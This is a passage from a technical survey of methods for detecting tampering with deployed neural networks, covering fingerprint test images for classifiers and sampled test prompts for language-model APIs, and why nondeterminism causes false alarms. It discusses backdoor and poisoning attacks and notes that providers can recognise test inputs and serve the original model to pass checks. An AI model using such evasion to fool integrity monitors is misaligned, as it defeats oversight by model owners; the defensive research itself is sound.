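Bai and colleagues offer a proof that sensitivity rises with *K*, the number of tied classes, but it does not directly show that the classifier's label becomes more likely to change. They measure sensitivity as the cross-entropy between the probabilities before and after tampering, and assume that tampering is equally likely to move the boundary in any direction. The expected change in each probability is then zero, and the cross-entropy reduces to $\log K$. A tied prediction already has this cross-entropy when nobody has tampered with the model, so the proof shows that the classifier is less certain when more classes tie.

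If *K* classes tie exactly for the top score on a test input and tampering shifts their scores at random, each class is equally likely to come out ahead, so the recorded label survives with probability $1/K$. The label therefore changes half the time with two classes and 90% of the time with ten. Real ties are inexact and real tampering isn't random, so actual rates are lower, but they also rise with *K*. When an attacker altered a CIFAR-10 classifier just enough to misclassify chosen images, a single test image exposed the change 35.7% of the time with *K* = 2 and 65.2% of the time with *K* = 10.

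Bai and colleagues tested six kinds of tampering, including pruning, backdoors and flipped bits, with ten altered classifiers for each. Five images were enough to detect the tampering in every trial when *K* was more than 8 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and more than 6 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Sensitive samples did slightly better in one case, when a single image was used with *K* set to 2 against a backdoor attack that mainly alters the last layer.

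The method also generates test images faster, taking 3.9 seconds per image for a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, compared with 17 for PublicCheck and 141 for sensitive samples. Sensitive samples are slow to generate because *S* is made of gradients, so each step of the ascent has to calculate how those gradients change with every pixel.

Unlike PublicCheck, this search uses the classifier's weights. Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage not to need them, since a model may be sealed in an executable file or have no gradients. Bai and colleagues reply that the owner has the weights anyway and can pass the finished images to a trusted third party. They add that people who build a test from a model they can't inspect may record its answers after someone has already altered it. Bai and colleagues' argument seems stronger for a neural network whose owner kept a copy.

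### Steep boundaries

Two images can be equally close to a tie between their top two classes, yet tampering with the classifier can change the label of only one. Suppose the top two classes have scores of 2.0 and 1.9 on one image, and 20.0 and 19.9 on another. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the classifier gives the two classes the same odds on both images. If tampering raises the lower score by 1%, it becomes 1.919 on the first image, which keeps its label, and 20.099 on the second, which changes label.

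Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, use this effect by placing test images near "steep" boundaries, where the output responds sharply to changes in the weights. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, give the objective as minimising

$$\text{Var}(z_{\text{top } K}) - \lambda \, \|z_{\text{top } K}\|,$$

where $z_{\text{top } K}$ is the list of the *K* highest scores. The first term falls as the scores draw level. The second rewards large scores, and λ sets its weight. The method thus combines the near-ties of the boundary approach with the strong response to weights that sensitive samples aim for, without having to calculate the slow gradient of a gradient. It also spreads the images along the boundary so that they don't all test the same part. Bai, Li and colleagues report that it beats the earlier label-only methods in both sensitivity and speed.

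### Disagreement with modified copies

He, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe a method called MiSentry in *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models*. The owner makes modified copies of the classifier and searches for images on which the copies' predictions differ as much as possible from the original's. The search uses meta-learning, a form of training meant to produce results that carry over to new cases, in this case kinds of tampering not included among the copies.

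PublicCheck has an optional version of the same idea, in which the owner compares a stand-in for the classifier with one attacked copy of the stand-in. With a single test image, this raised backdoor detection by 22 percentage points on handwritten digits and about 11 on CIFAR-10.

With this method, the owner measures the effect of tampering instead of estimating it from a gradient or a tie, but the images may work less well against changes unlike those in the collection. A wide range of changes would help, and the team's public toolkit, CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, can produce many. The toolkit covers fine-tuning, retraining, distillation, quantisation, pruning, several backdoor and poisoning attacks, and "unlearning", which removes the effect of some training data.

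MiSentry also keeps the entropy of the classifier's output within the range typical of ordinary images, to make the test harder for the provider to recognise. This rules out many of the near-ties that the boundary methods search for.

### How the methods compare

Each team tested its method on classifiers and attacks it chose itself, so their figures are hard to compare. Hoque and colleagues ran all five methods on the same 270 altered models, 30 for each of nine combinations of network and dataset. The alterations were light fine-tuning, targeted misclassification, backdoors, bit flips, quantisation and pruning. The table gives the share of test images that changed label. The last column gives the number of images needed for a 95% chance of at least one changed label, calculated from that share assuming images change independently.

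| Method | What it looks for | Images that changed label | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep boundary | Tied classes with large scores | 49% | 5 |
| Intersecting boundaries | Tied classes | 46% | 5 |
| PublicCheck | The point where the label changes | 29% | 9 |
| MiSentry | Disagreement with modified copies | 21% | 13 |
| Sensitive samples | A large gradient | 13% | 22 |
| Ordinary images | – | 7% | 41 |

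The numbers in the last column are optimistic for the mildest tampering because the shares are averages over mild and severe changes. An owner worried about light fine-tuning would need more images.

The steep-boundary method does only slightly better than intersecting boundaries here. The result for sensitive samples is far below the 50% to 98% that He and colleagues reported for a single image. Part of the gap may come from the newer, larger networks and the milder changes. The objective itself is probably also a cause, since a large gradient makes the probabilities move but doesn't ensure that a small movement changes the label. MiSentry's ranking may be partly due to its limit on entropy. On one ImageNet classifier, 24% of its images changed label at the default setting, and 17.6% did when Hoque and colleagues narrowed the permitted range.

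These figures assume that the provider treats test images like any other query. Hoque and colleagues also show that a provider can often recognise these images and answer with the original model.

### The cost of seeing only a label

The choice of image would matter much less if the brightness classifier's API also returned probabilities. If the classifier converts $2x - 1$ into a probability of "day" with the usual logistic function, the image at 0.3 has a probability of 0.401 before the 1% change and 0.403 after it. The label is "night" both times, but the tampering is detectable if the API returns probabilities to three decimal places. With two decimal places, both probabilities round to 0.40, so this image no longer detects the change.

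He and colleagues measured this effect on their tampered classifiers. The table shows how often one sensitive image exposed each change, depending on what the API returned.

| Change | Top label | Top three labels | All probabilities, one decimal | All probabilities, two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in face classifier | 94.1% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Stop sign read as any other sign | 87.7% | 100% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
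| Stop sign read as speed limit | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 50.3% | 100% | 54.1% | 71.2% |

Returning only the top label hinders detection most when the model has been compressed. The owner then needed six images to reach a 99.5% detection rate, but only one when the API returned the top three labels. A list of three labels changes if any of them swaps places or drops out, so tampering can show in more ways.

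Rounded probabilities helped less than one might expect. The traffic-sign classifier gave most signs other than the predicted one probabilities so small that they rounded to zero, which hid any changes in them. For the compressed classifier, comparing only the top probability to two decimals on two images detected the compression 70% of the time, compared with 85% for comparing labels, because most of the top probabilities rounded to 100% both before and after compression.

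The boundary methods recover much of the information lost when an API returns only labels, but they require more work before the model goes online. The check itself is fast in either case. Wang and colleagues verified five images in less than a second.

### One changed label counts as tampering

In their label-only form, these methods share a decision rule. The owner stores test images $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ with the original labels $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, and declares the endpoint's model $f'$ altered if

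$$f'(s_i) \neq r_i \quad \text{for at least one } i.$$

The rule doesn't show how large the change is or whether it was malicious. He and colleagues note that their method can't tell an attack from a legitimate update, so the owner has to make a new set of test images after every update. A changed model can also match on all *n* images. If a particular change has a 10% chance of flipping each image's label, five images miss it 59% of the time.

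The rule makes no allowance for error on an unaltered model. He and colleagues say that their method produces no false alarms, but they infer this from a neural network's calculations being deterministic rather than from a measured rate. The inference is reasonable when the hardware and software are identical. When they differ, images whose top labels are nearly tied can change label without any tampering. If each of ten images had just a 0.5% chance of changing label on an honest endpoint, about 5% of checks would end in a false accusation, and adding images to catch subtler tampering would raise that figure.

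The rule therefore requires an unaltered model to repeat its answers exactly. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *RESF* that the randomness of language models undermines the premise of fingerprints built for deterministic models.

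## Why an honest generative model fails a check for identical answers

Suppose a verifier applies the classifier rule to a language model. The verifier records the likeliest first token for each of *n* prompts, later sends each prompt once, and declares tampering if any token differs from the record. If the unaltered model gives each recorded token with probability *q*, the false-alarm rate is

$$1 - q^n.$$

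For a classifier that always repeats itself, the probability *q* of repeating a recorded answer is 1, and the false accusation rate is zero. With *q* at 0.9 and five prompts, an unaltered model matches all five recorded answers $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time, so the verifier falsely accuses it in 41% of checks.

| Probability of the recorded token | False alarms, 1 prompt | 5 prompts | 10 prompts |
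|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 0.71 | 29% | 82% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

The value 0.71 comes from commercial endpoints. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used the reseller OpenRouter to ask 165 models questions with one-word answers, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". At a temperature of 1, a model's most common answer to a question typically made up 71% of its answers to that question. These questions invite variety, and models would answer more consistently if asked for the capital of France.

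The table assumes the verifier knows the most likely token. A verifier who instead stores a single sampled answer will see fewer matches on average, because that answer may be unusual. With probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for "sunny", "cold" and "purple", two independent samples agree only 51% of the time. Longer answers match even less often. If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.99, the model repeats the whole answer only 37% of the time.

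### Near-ties become coin tosses

A verifier could use only prompts whose answers almost always begin with the same token, but tampering rarely changes those answers. Fingerprints built for classifiers use inputs on which two or more answers are nearly tied, and sampling makes those answers the least repeatable.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.501 and answer B 0.499, and tampering swaps the two probabilities. A classifier that always returns the more probable answer gives A before the change and B after it, so one query exposes the tampering. A language model sampling at temperature 1 answers A about half the time in both cases, so a check that expects A would flag the unaltered model 49.9% of the time and the altered one 50.1%. Telling the two apart by counting answers would take about 390,000 queries for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate.

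False alarms become more frequent as the number of equally likely answers grows. An untampered model that samples from ten equally likely tokens fails to repeat the recorded token 90% of the time.

The conflict is easy to see in the mathematics of a two-way choice. If the likelier answer has probability *p*, a small change δ in the gap between the two scores moves that probability by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

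The variance of one sampled answer, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B, is also $p(1-p)$. Both quantities peak at $p = 0.5$, so the prompts most sensitive to a change in the scores also have the most variable answers when the scores stay the same.

Near-ties cause false alarms when a verifier judges the model by one answer per prompt, but they remain useful to a verifier who samples many answers and compares their frequencies. For a given δ, the number of queries needed is roughly proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, so a prompt at *p* = 0.5 needs about 1/25 as many queries as a prompt at *p* = 0.99.

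### Rounding under greedy decoding

Greedy decoding should remove the coin toss, but in practice the scores themselves vary slightly.

Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds 1.00012 to 1.

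A customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the answer. Thinking Machines Lab argues that, when a language model generates text, the variation does not come from the parallel parts of a graphics chip finishing in an unpredictable order, as is often claimed. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

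In "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the other requests can also affect which parts process a given token, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR*.

These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when the top two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from two greedy runs of the same model. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two runs picked different words and their texts differed from that point on.

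Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often this should happen. Let *g* be the gap between the two highest scores at some position in the text, and Δ the amount by which that gap differs between two types of chip. The chance that the chips choose different tokens is about

$$p_{\text{flip}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(g < |\Delta|).$$

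The estimate includes a factor of one half because only a shift towards the second token reverses the order. In their tests on three small models, about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, meaning the most likely token was at most about 10% more probable than the next. The typical shift between chips in BF16 was 0.063. The share of positions with a gap below a small threshold is roughly proportional to that threshold, so about 0.6% of positions have a gap below 0.063, and half of these, or about 0.3% of tokens, should flip. Over *L* tokens, the chance of at least one flip is $1 - (1 - p_{\text{flip}})^L$, or about 61% for 300 tokens and 96% for 1,000. The predicted flip rates were typically about one and a half times the measured rates.

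A one-token answer to an ordinary prompt is therefore fairly safe under greedy decoding, but an answer to a prompt chosen for a near-tie is not. If the prompt's gap is far below 0.063, moving to another type of chip could change the token almost half the time. The risk is lower on a single type of chip, where Cooper and colleagues found exactly the same gap at 95% to 99% of positions when only the batches varied. But API customers seldom know which chips a provider uses, and it may use several kinds.

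The serving software can also change the prompt. Llama 3.2's standard chat template inserts the current date, so a verifier who records answers on Monday and checks them on Tuesday sends the model different text. In one of Cooper and colleagues' comparisons, the change of date raised the share of prompts with differing answers by up to 37.6 percentage points.

### How often greedy answers differ

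Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. A verifier who required an exact match with that answer would have rejected the honest model 92% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", so a check of only the first 103 tokens would have rejected the model less than 1% of the time.

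Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, varied only the load on a server. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems in small batches, in larger batches and all at once. The table compares their results with other measurements of greedy decoding.

| Source | What varied | Answers compared | Share that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Type and number of chips, batch size | A reasoning model's solutions to mathematics problems | Over 90% |
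| Cooper and colleagues | Type of chip | Three models' answers on four benchmarks | 31–100% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Batches on one type of chip | The same | 0–25% |
| Xin and colleagues | Server load | Two models' solutions to school mathematics problems | 37% and 60% |
| Bruckner | Repeated queries to one provider | One-word answers | 10% |
| Bruckner | Repeated queries, all providers pooled | One-word answers | 16% |

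Bruckner measured the share of questions that got more than one answer in a few tries, usually three. These figures are the closest to what a customer would see, and even one-word answers sometimes changed between tries. Bruckner could not see how the providers ran the models, so the figures may reflect causes other than rounding.

Higher precision makes flips rarer but doesn't rule them out. When Yuan and colleagues ran the same reasoning model in FP32, a 32-bit format, 2.2% of the solutions differed instead of over 90%. FP32 also required twice the memory and time. Flips would still be a risk on inputs selected for extremely close ties.

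### The price of exact repetition

Software can remove the effect of batch size by always adding numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab used this "batch-invariant" computation, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds on standard software, 55 seconds on the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after one component was improved.

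Making one customer's answers repeatable can also slow down other customers' requests. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Because of that request, the server ran the whole batch on the slower software, which cut its output by 56%.

Newer methods add much less running time. Xin and colleagues report that the repeatable modes built into two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, with the worst results on overloaded servers. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, because it keeps the fast routines and fixes only the few settings through which the batch influences the choice of routine. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a method that keeps the shape of the batch constant. This added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time in tests with batches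 of four.

Slowness is therefore becoming a weaker objection to repeatable answers. The larger difficulty for a verifier is that only the provider can install the software. Detent's answers also match only within one deployment, so the verifier would need the same chips, software and settings as the provider. Cooper and colleagues went further and fixed the order of most calculations across three types of chip. Answers then matched completely in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and differed on one problem in the twelfth. The provider would still have to adopt their method, and no such method makes answers repeat when the endpoint samples with fresh randomness.

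### Seeds, votes and matching by meaning

Some APIs accept a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random numbers used in sampling. Most serving software adds seeded noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With the seed fixed, sampling works much like greedy decoding, and when two tokens' totals are nearly tied, the one picked can still change between runs.

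Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when a verifier recomputed each one with the same seed and the same preceding text. At exactly 98%, an honest model would fail at least one of five single-token checks about 10% of the time. Other customers' settings can also change a model's answers. Xin and colleagues tested seeded sampling in SGLang's repeatable mode and found that answers changed in all 20 cases where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

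A majority vote works better for prompts with a clear favourite answer. Suppose the verifier sends each of the five prompts nine times and compares only the most common answer to each. With *q* at 0.9, the false-alarm rate falls from 41% to under 0.5%, but the check takes 45 queries instead of five. If a prompt's two leading answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, however, keeping the chance of a wrong majority below 5% takes about 6,800 queries for that prompt alone.

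Majority voting also discards evidence. If tampering lowers the probability of the recorded answer from 0.9 to 0.6, a hundred queries should return it about 60 times instead of 90. That is a large difference, but the recorded answer is still the majority, so the endpoint passes.

A verifier could instead compare meanings, accepting any wording that leads to the same conclusion. In Xin and colleagues' test of two models on 1,319 problems, server load changed the text of one model's responses to 60% of the problems, but changed the final answer to only 2.5%. For the other model, the, figures were 37% and 1.2%. At the 2.5% rate, a verifier that required matching final answers on five problems would still wrongly flag an honest model 12% of the time.

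Matching by meaning also makes substitution harder to detect. The two models in that test, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B, come from different developers, but each solved about 94% or 95% of the problems, so they must have agreed on at least 88% of the final answers. A provider that replaced one with the other would pass a check of five randomly chosen problems at least 54% of the time.

### The classifier methods on a language model

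Hu and colleagues tested two of the classifier methods, sensitive samples and PublicCheck, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They treated the most likely token at one fixed position as the class label. They then fine-tuned the model on poisoned data by training all its weights, only those in the last three layers, or a small set of added weights (LoRA). The table shows how often a single test prompt detected the change.

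| Method | All weights | Last three layers | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 15.4% | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| PublicCheck | 11.1% | 14.2% | 12.1% |
| Unoptimised prompts with a statistical test | 23.7% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| RESF, the team's own method | 89.4% | 62.1% | 42.3% |

The team blames the poor results of the adapted methods on false alarms, saying randomness often changes the top token and makes the check flag intact models. But it reports false-alarm rates only for RESF, which makes the detection rates of the other two methods hard to interpret. If a method flagged both intact and altered models 12% of the time, a flag would be almost no evidence that a model had been altered.

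The explanation also fits the results poorly. Frequent random changes would make the check flag altered models often too, yet it flagged at most 15% of them. The adapted methods may instead have produced prompts that are insensitive to changes in the model. Both methods were designed to make small, continuous adjustments to an image, but a prompt consists of separate tokens.

Unoptimised prompts judged with RESF's statistical test, which can query each prompt up to 100 times, did better than both adapted methods. This suggests that the decision rule matters as well as the choice of prompt. However, the experiment covers only one very small model, and the arithmetic and the measured variation in honest endpoints are stronger reasons not to require identical answers.

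### What can replace the identical answer

One option is to record a set of permitted answers. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stores the tokens that top-k and top-p sampling would allow at a chosen position, and flags the model if it produces any other. In the formula $1 - q^n$, *q* is now the probability of the whole set. If the honest endpoint samples only from that set, *q* is 1 and sampling causes no false alarms. But tampering can change the probabilities within the set without producing a forbidden token. A model that moved from 73% "sunny" and 27% "cold" to an even split would pass.

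The verifier can detect such a shift by sampling each prompt repeatedly and comparing the distribution of answers with the reference model's. When Bruckner asked each model thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while GPT-4o gave various numbers, including 42, 37 and 57. A single 42 could easily come from either model, but thirty in a row would be very unlikely from GPT-4o.

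A verifier who has the weights and knows the seed can instead recompute which token the endpoint should have chosen. To allow for rounding, Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total in the verifier's own calculation. An honest provider's token usually matches, and when it doesn't, the shortfall is usually small. The verifier averages the shortfall over many tokens and sets the threshold using trusted runs on every kind of hardware the provider may legitimately use.

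## Sensitive test prompts for language models with random outputs

Two methods published in 2025 by largely the same researchers adapt sensitive fingerprints to language models. With ESF (Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting), the verifier checks whether the endpoint's answer begins with a token from a recorded set of permitted tokens. With RESF (Regularized-Entropy-Sensitive Fingerprinting), the verifier samples many answers and compares their frequencies with recorded probabilities.

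Both methods need the model's weights to find the test prompts, but not to run the test. The owner finds the prompts and gives them to a trusted third party, and the verifier then needs only text from the endpoint. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that needing the weights rules out closed models unless the developer cooperates.

### How ESF finds its prompts

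In ESF, Bai and colleagues adapt the measure used to find sensitive samples for classifiers. A prompt's sensitivity *S* is the length of the gradient of the next-token scores with respect to the weights. As with images, raising *S* directly requires taking the gradient of a gradient at every step, which needs a great deal of computation for a model with billions of weights.

ESF avoids the cost by considering only the last layer. That layer multiplies a list of values *h*, the output of the penultimate layer, by a matrix of weights. Each score is a weighted sum of the values in *h*, so the rate at which it changes with a weight is simply the value that the weight multiplies. If *h* is (3, 4), raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03. If *h* is (30, 40), the same change raises it by 0.3. Summed over a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the last layer's sensitivity is exactly

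$$S_L(x) = \sqrt{V} \, \|h\|.$$

Since *V* is fixed, the owner only has to find prompts that make *h* long, which requires computing an ordinary gradient. On two GPUs, this cut the time per prompt for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 from 17 minutes to 5, and the memory from 105 GB to 66 GB.

Tampering can affect any layer, so the shortcut works only if prompts that are sensitive in the last layer are also sensitive in the others. Bai and colleagues prove that the sensitivities of any two layers stay within constant factors of each other, but they assume that no layer's weight matrix ever reduces an input to nearly zero. Language models contain matrices with fewer outputs than inputs, which always do this to some inputs. The experiments are better evidence, and they show that raising the last layer's sensitivity on Qwen2.5-0.5B also raised the sensitivity of the whole model. Prompts optimised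 with the full gradient were somewhat better at detecting a backdoor trained into the last three layers. A single such prompt detected it 62% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 48% for an ESF prompt, and the gap was 2 to 9 percentage points on the four other models.

A long *h* makes the scores change, but the answer may stay the same. If one token leads another by 10 points, reducing the lead to 9 lowers the leading token's probability only from 99.995% to 99.988%. The paper's proof that sensitive prompts produce visible changes assumes that any change in the scores changes the softmax probabilities by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. That assumption fails when one token is nearly certain.

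### Checking answers against the permitted tokens

The team generated 2,500 prompts for each model and kept the 500 most sensitive. At the reported speed, generating 2,500 prompts for LLaMA-3-8B one at a time would take almost nine days. For each prompt, the owner records the 50 most likely first tokens. The verifier declares tampering if any answer begins with a token that is not among the 50 recorded for its prompt.

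If the endpoint uses a top-k of 50 or less, an unaltered model passes whichever tokens it samples. The temperature doesn't matter, because it changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. Rounding could swap the 50th and 51st tokens, but the model rarely samples either.

Bai and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. With a single prompt, the detection rate for tampering ranged from 43.4%, for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model stored in 8 bits, to 100%, for LLaMA-3-8B with all its weights fine-tuned. Five prompts detected every kind of tampering at least 99.2% of the time. One prompt detected substitution by another developer's model at least 99.8% of the time, but detected substitution by a larger or smaller model from the same family only 67% to 91% of the time.

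The five prompts work better if they differ from one another. ESF picks the first at random, then repeatedly adds the prompt whose penultimate-layer output is farthest from the nearest output of those already chosen. Two prompts chosen this way detected a backdoor in the last three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B 88.2% of the time, compared with 61.6% for two chosen at random. A single prompt detected it 47.6% of the time, so two independent prompts would detect it about 73% of the time. Prompts therefore tend to miss the same changes when chosen at random and different changes when widely spaced. The published proof for this selection rule uses an upper limit on the length of *h* as if it were a lower one, so only these measurements support the rule.

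The verifier can also check more tokens in each answer. Checking the first three instead of only the first raised single-prompt detection of the same backdoor from 47.6% to 62.4%. The third token alone was slightly worse at detecting the backdoor than the first, because its permitted set has to allow for different tokens before it.

Chauvin and colleagues found that two of 131 endpoints hid the model's reasoning text, so customers could not see the first token the model produced.

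### When the endpoint samples more widely

An endpoint with a top-k above 50 can produce a token outside the recorded set even if no one has tampered with the model. The table shows how often the test detected a backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B with one prompt under four sampling settings, and how often it flagged the unaltered model.

| Top-k | Top-p | Backdoor by LoRA | Backdoor in last three layers | False alarms, one prompt | False alarms, five prompts |
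|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 98.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 92.4% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.92 | 70.4% | 59.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 62.2% | 47.8% | 11.2% | 2.8% |

The detection rates are the opposite of what one would expect. Narrow sampling restricts an altered model to its few most likely tokens, and light fine-tuning should rarely push those out of the original model's top 50. Shortening the recorded sets to match each setting would explain the pattern, but Bai and colleagues describe the sets as fixed at 50 tokens.

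The false-alarm rates in the last row also conflict with the stated rule. Since one unexpected token is enough to flag the model, adding four more prompts can only raise the rate. Five independent prompts with a rate of 11.2% each would produce a false alarm 45% of the time, not 2.8%.

An API that doesn't limit top-k poses the same problem. If the tokens outside the recorded 50 have a combined probability of 1% on each prompt, a check with five prompts flags an unaltered model about 5% of the time.

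### Measuring sensitivity with entropy

RESF can also detect tampering that only shifts probabilities within a permitted set, because the verifier samples each prompt repeatedly. Hu and colleagues treat detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the weights are the original $\theta_0$, and the alternative is that they are $\theta_0 + \Delta$ for some unknown change $\Delta$.

If the verifier knew $\Delta$, the best test would be to calculate how much likelier the observed tokens are under one set of weights than under the other. The average evidence per token from an unaltered model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

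$$D = \sum_y p_0(y) \log \frac{p_0(y)}{p_\Delta(y)},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_\Delta$ are the token probabilities before and after tampering. Suppose tampering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%. Then *D* is 0.23. For a fixed false-alarm rate and a large number of queries, each extra query multiplies the chance of missing the change by about $e^{-0.23}$, or 0.8. The owner therefore wants prompts with a large *D*.

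For a small change in the weights, *D* is approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \Delta^{T} F \Delta.$$

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the token probabilities respond to changes in each direction. The owner doesn't know the direction of $\Delta$, so a natural goal is to maximise the average *D* over all directions. This average is proportional to the trace of *F*, the sum of its diagonal entries. Calculating the trace requires a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary.

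Hu and colleagues replace it with something cheaper. The entropy of the model's next token,

$$H(x) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y),$$

is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. They define a prompt's sensitivity as the length of the entropy's gradient with respect to the weights, $S(x) = \|\nabla_\theta H(x)\|$, and show that

$$\text{tr}(F) \ge \frac{S(x)^2}{(\log |V|)^2},$$

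where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Their proof wrongly treats the logarithm of a probability as bounded, but the inequality can be proved another way. It guarantees that a prompt with a high *S* has a high trace. A prompt with a low *S* can have a high trace too.

### Why the search avoids ties

A prompt with only two possible answers shows the difference. Let *z* be the gap between their scores, so that the likelier answer has probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The entropy changes with the gap at a rate of

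$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -p(1-p)\,z.$$

Entropy is at its maximum at a tie, where *z* and the gradient are both zero, so a small shift towards either answer barely changes the entropy. The Fisher information for the gap, however, is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at the tie.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Size of entropy gradient | Fisher information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
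| 0.7 | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.824 | 0.224 | 0.145 | 0.465 |
| 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.056 |

The entropy gradient peaks at a probability of about 0.82, so a search that maximises it avoids prompts that make the two answers equally likely. At the peak, however, each answer carries only 58% as much information about the score gap as it would at a tie. In a real model, the search can also raise *S* by finding prompts whose score gap is very responsive to the weights.

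RESF pushes further towards predictable answers by subtracting a multiple of the entropy:

$$J(x) = S(x) - \lambda H(x).$$

In the two-answer example, setting λ to 0.5 raises the best probability from 0.82 to 0.94. When λ is 1 or more, the best prompt is one whose answer is certain, which is useless for detecting small changes.

Chauvin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about ties for endpoints that run at very low temperatures. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable on a prompt with a single most likely token and ever easier to detect on a prompt with an exact tie. For two answers, the signal from a small change in the gap is proportional to $p(1-p)/T^2$, where *p* is the probability of one answer at temperature *T*. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes a tied prompt 100 times as informative, but it makes a prompt whose top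 answer started with probability 0.82 about 7,000 times less informative, because that answer becomes almost certain. RESF's choice of prompts therefore suits endpoints that sample at moderate temperatures.

To find a prompt, the owner first spends 500 steps adjusting a list of continuous values that stand in for its tokens, to raise *J*. Another 200 steps replace these values with real tokens. The resulting 20-token prompts look nothing like ordinary text, and a provider could exploit that difference. Each step again requires the gradient of a gradient, and the software can handle only one prompt at a time. Making 100 prompts for a 7-billion-weight model took about eight hours on two graphics processors, or nearly five minutes per prompt. ESF needs about two minutes per prompt for models of that size, but it generates 25 times as many prompts to choose from.

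### The first rule: an unexpected token too early

For each prompt, the owner runs the original model at temperature 0.7 and records every first token with probability above 1%. The remaining tokens have a combined probability $p_{\text{out}}$. The verifier then sends the prompt up to 100 times and applies two rules as the answers come in.

The first, Rule E, declares tampering if a token outside the recorded list appears within the first

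$$N_E = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1 - \alpha_E)}{\log(1 - p_{\text{out}})} \right\rceil$$

answers, where $\alpha_E$ is the permitted false-alarm rate, set at 1%. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.1%, $N_E$ is 11. An unaltered model has about a 1.1% chance of producing an unlisted token in 11 tries, so one that appears this early is suspicious. Rule E ignores one that first appears on the 12th try or later.

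Rounding $N_E$ up makes the verifier flag unaltered models too often on less predictable prompts. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 5%, the fraction is about 0.2 and $N_E$ rounds up to 1. The verifier then flags an unaltered model whenever its first answer is unlisted, which happens 5% of the time instead of the permitted 1%. Rounding down would keep to the limit, but the rule would never apply to such a prompt.

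### The second rule: a shape that no temperature explains

Rule P compares token frequencies with the recorded probabilities. It has to allow for differences in temperature, which can affect a model's answers as much as changing the model does. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between sets of whole answers from 41 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering a model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 shifted its answers by an average distance of 0.975, slightly more than the distance of 0.943 between different models from the same family.

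A change of temperature follows a simple pattern, however. If the recorded probabilities are $p_i$, changing the temperature turns them into

$$q_i(\beta) = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}},$$

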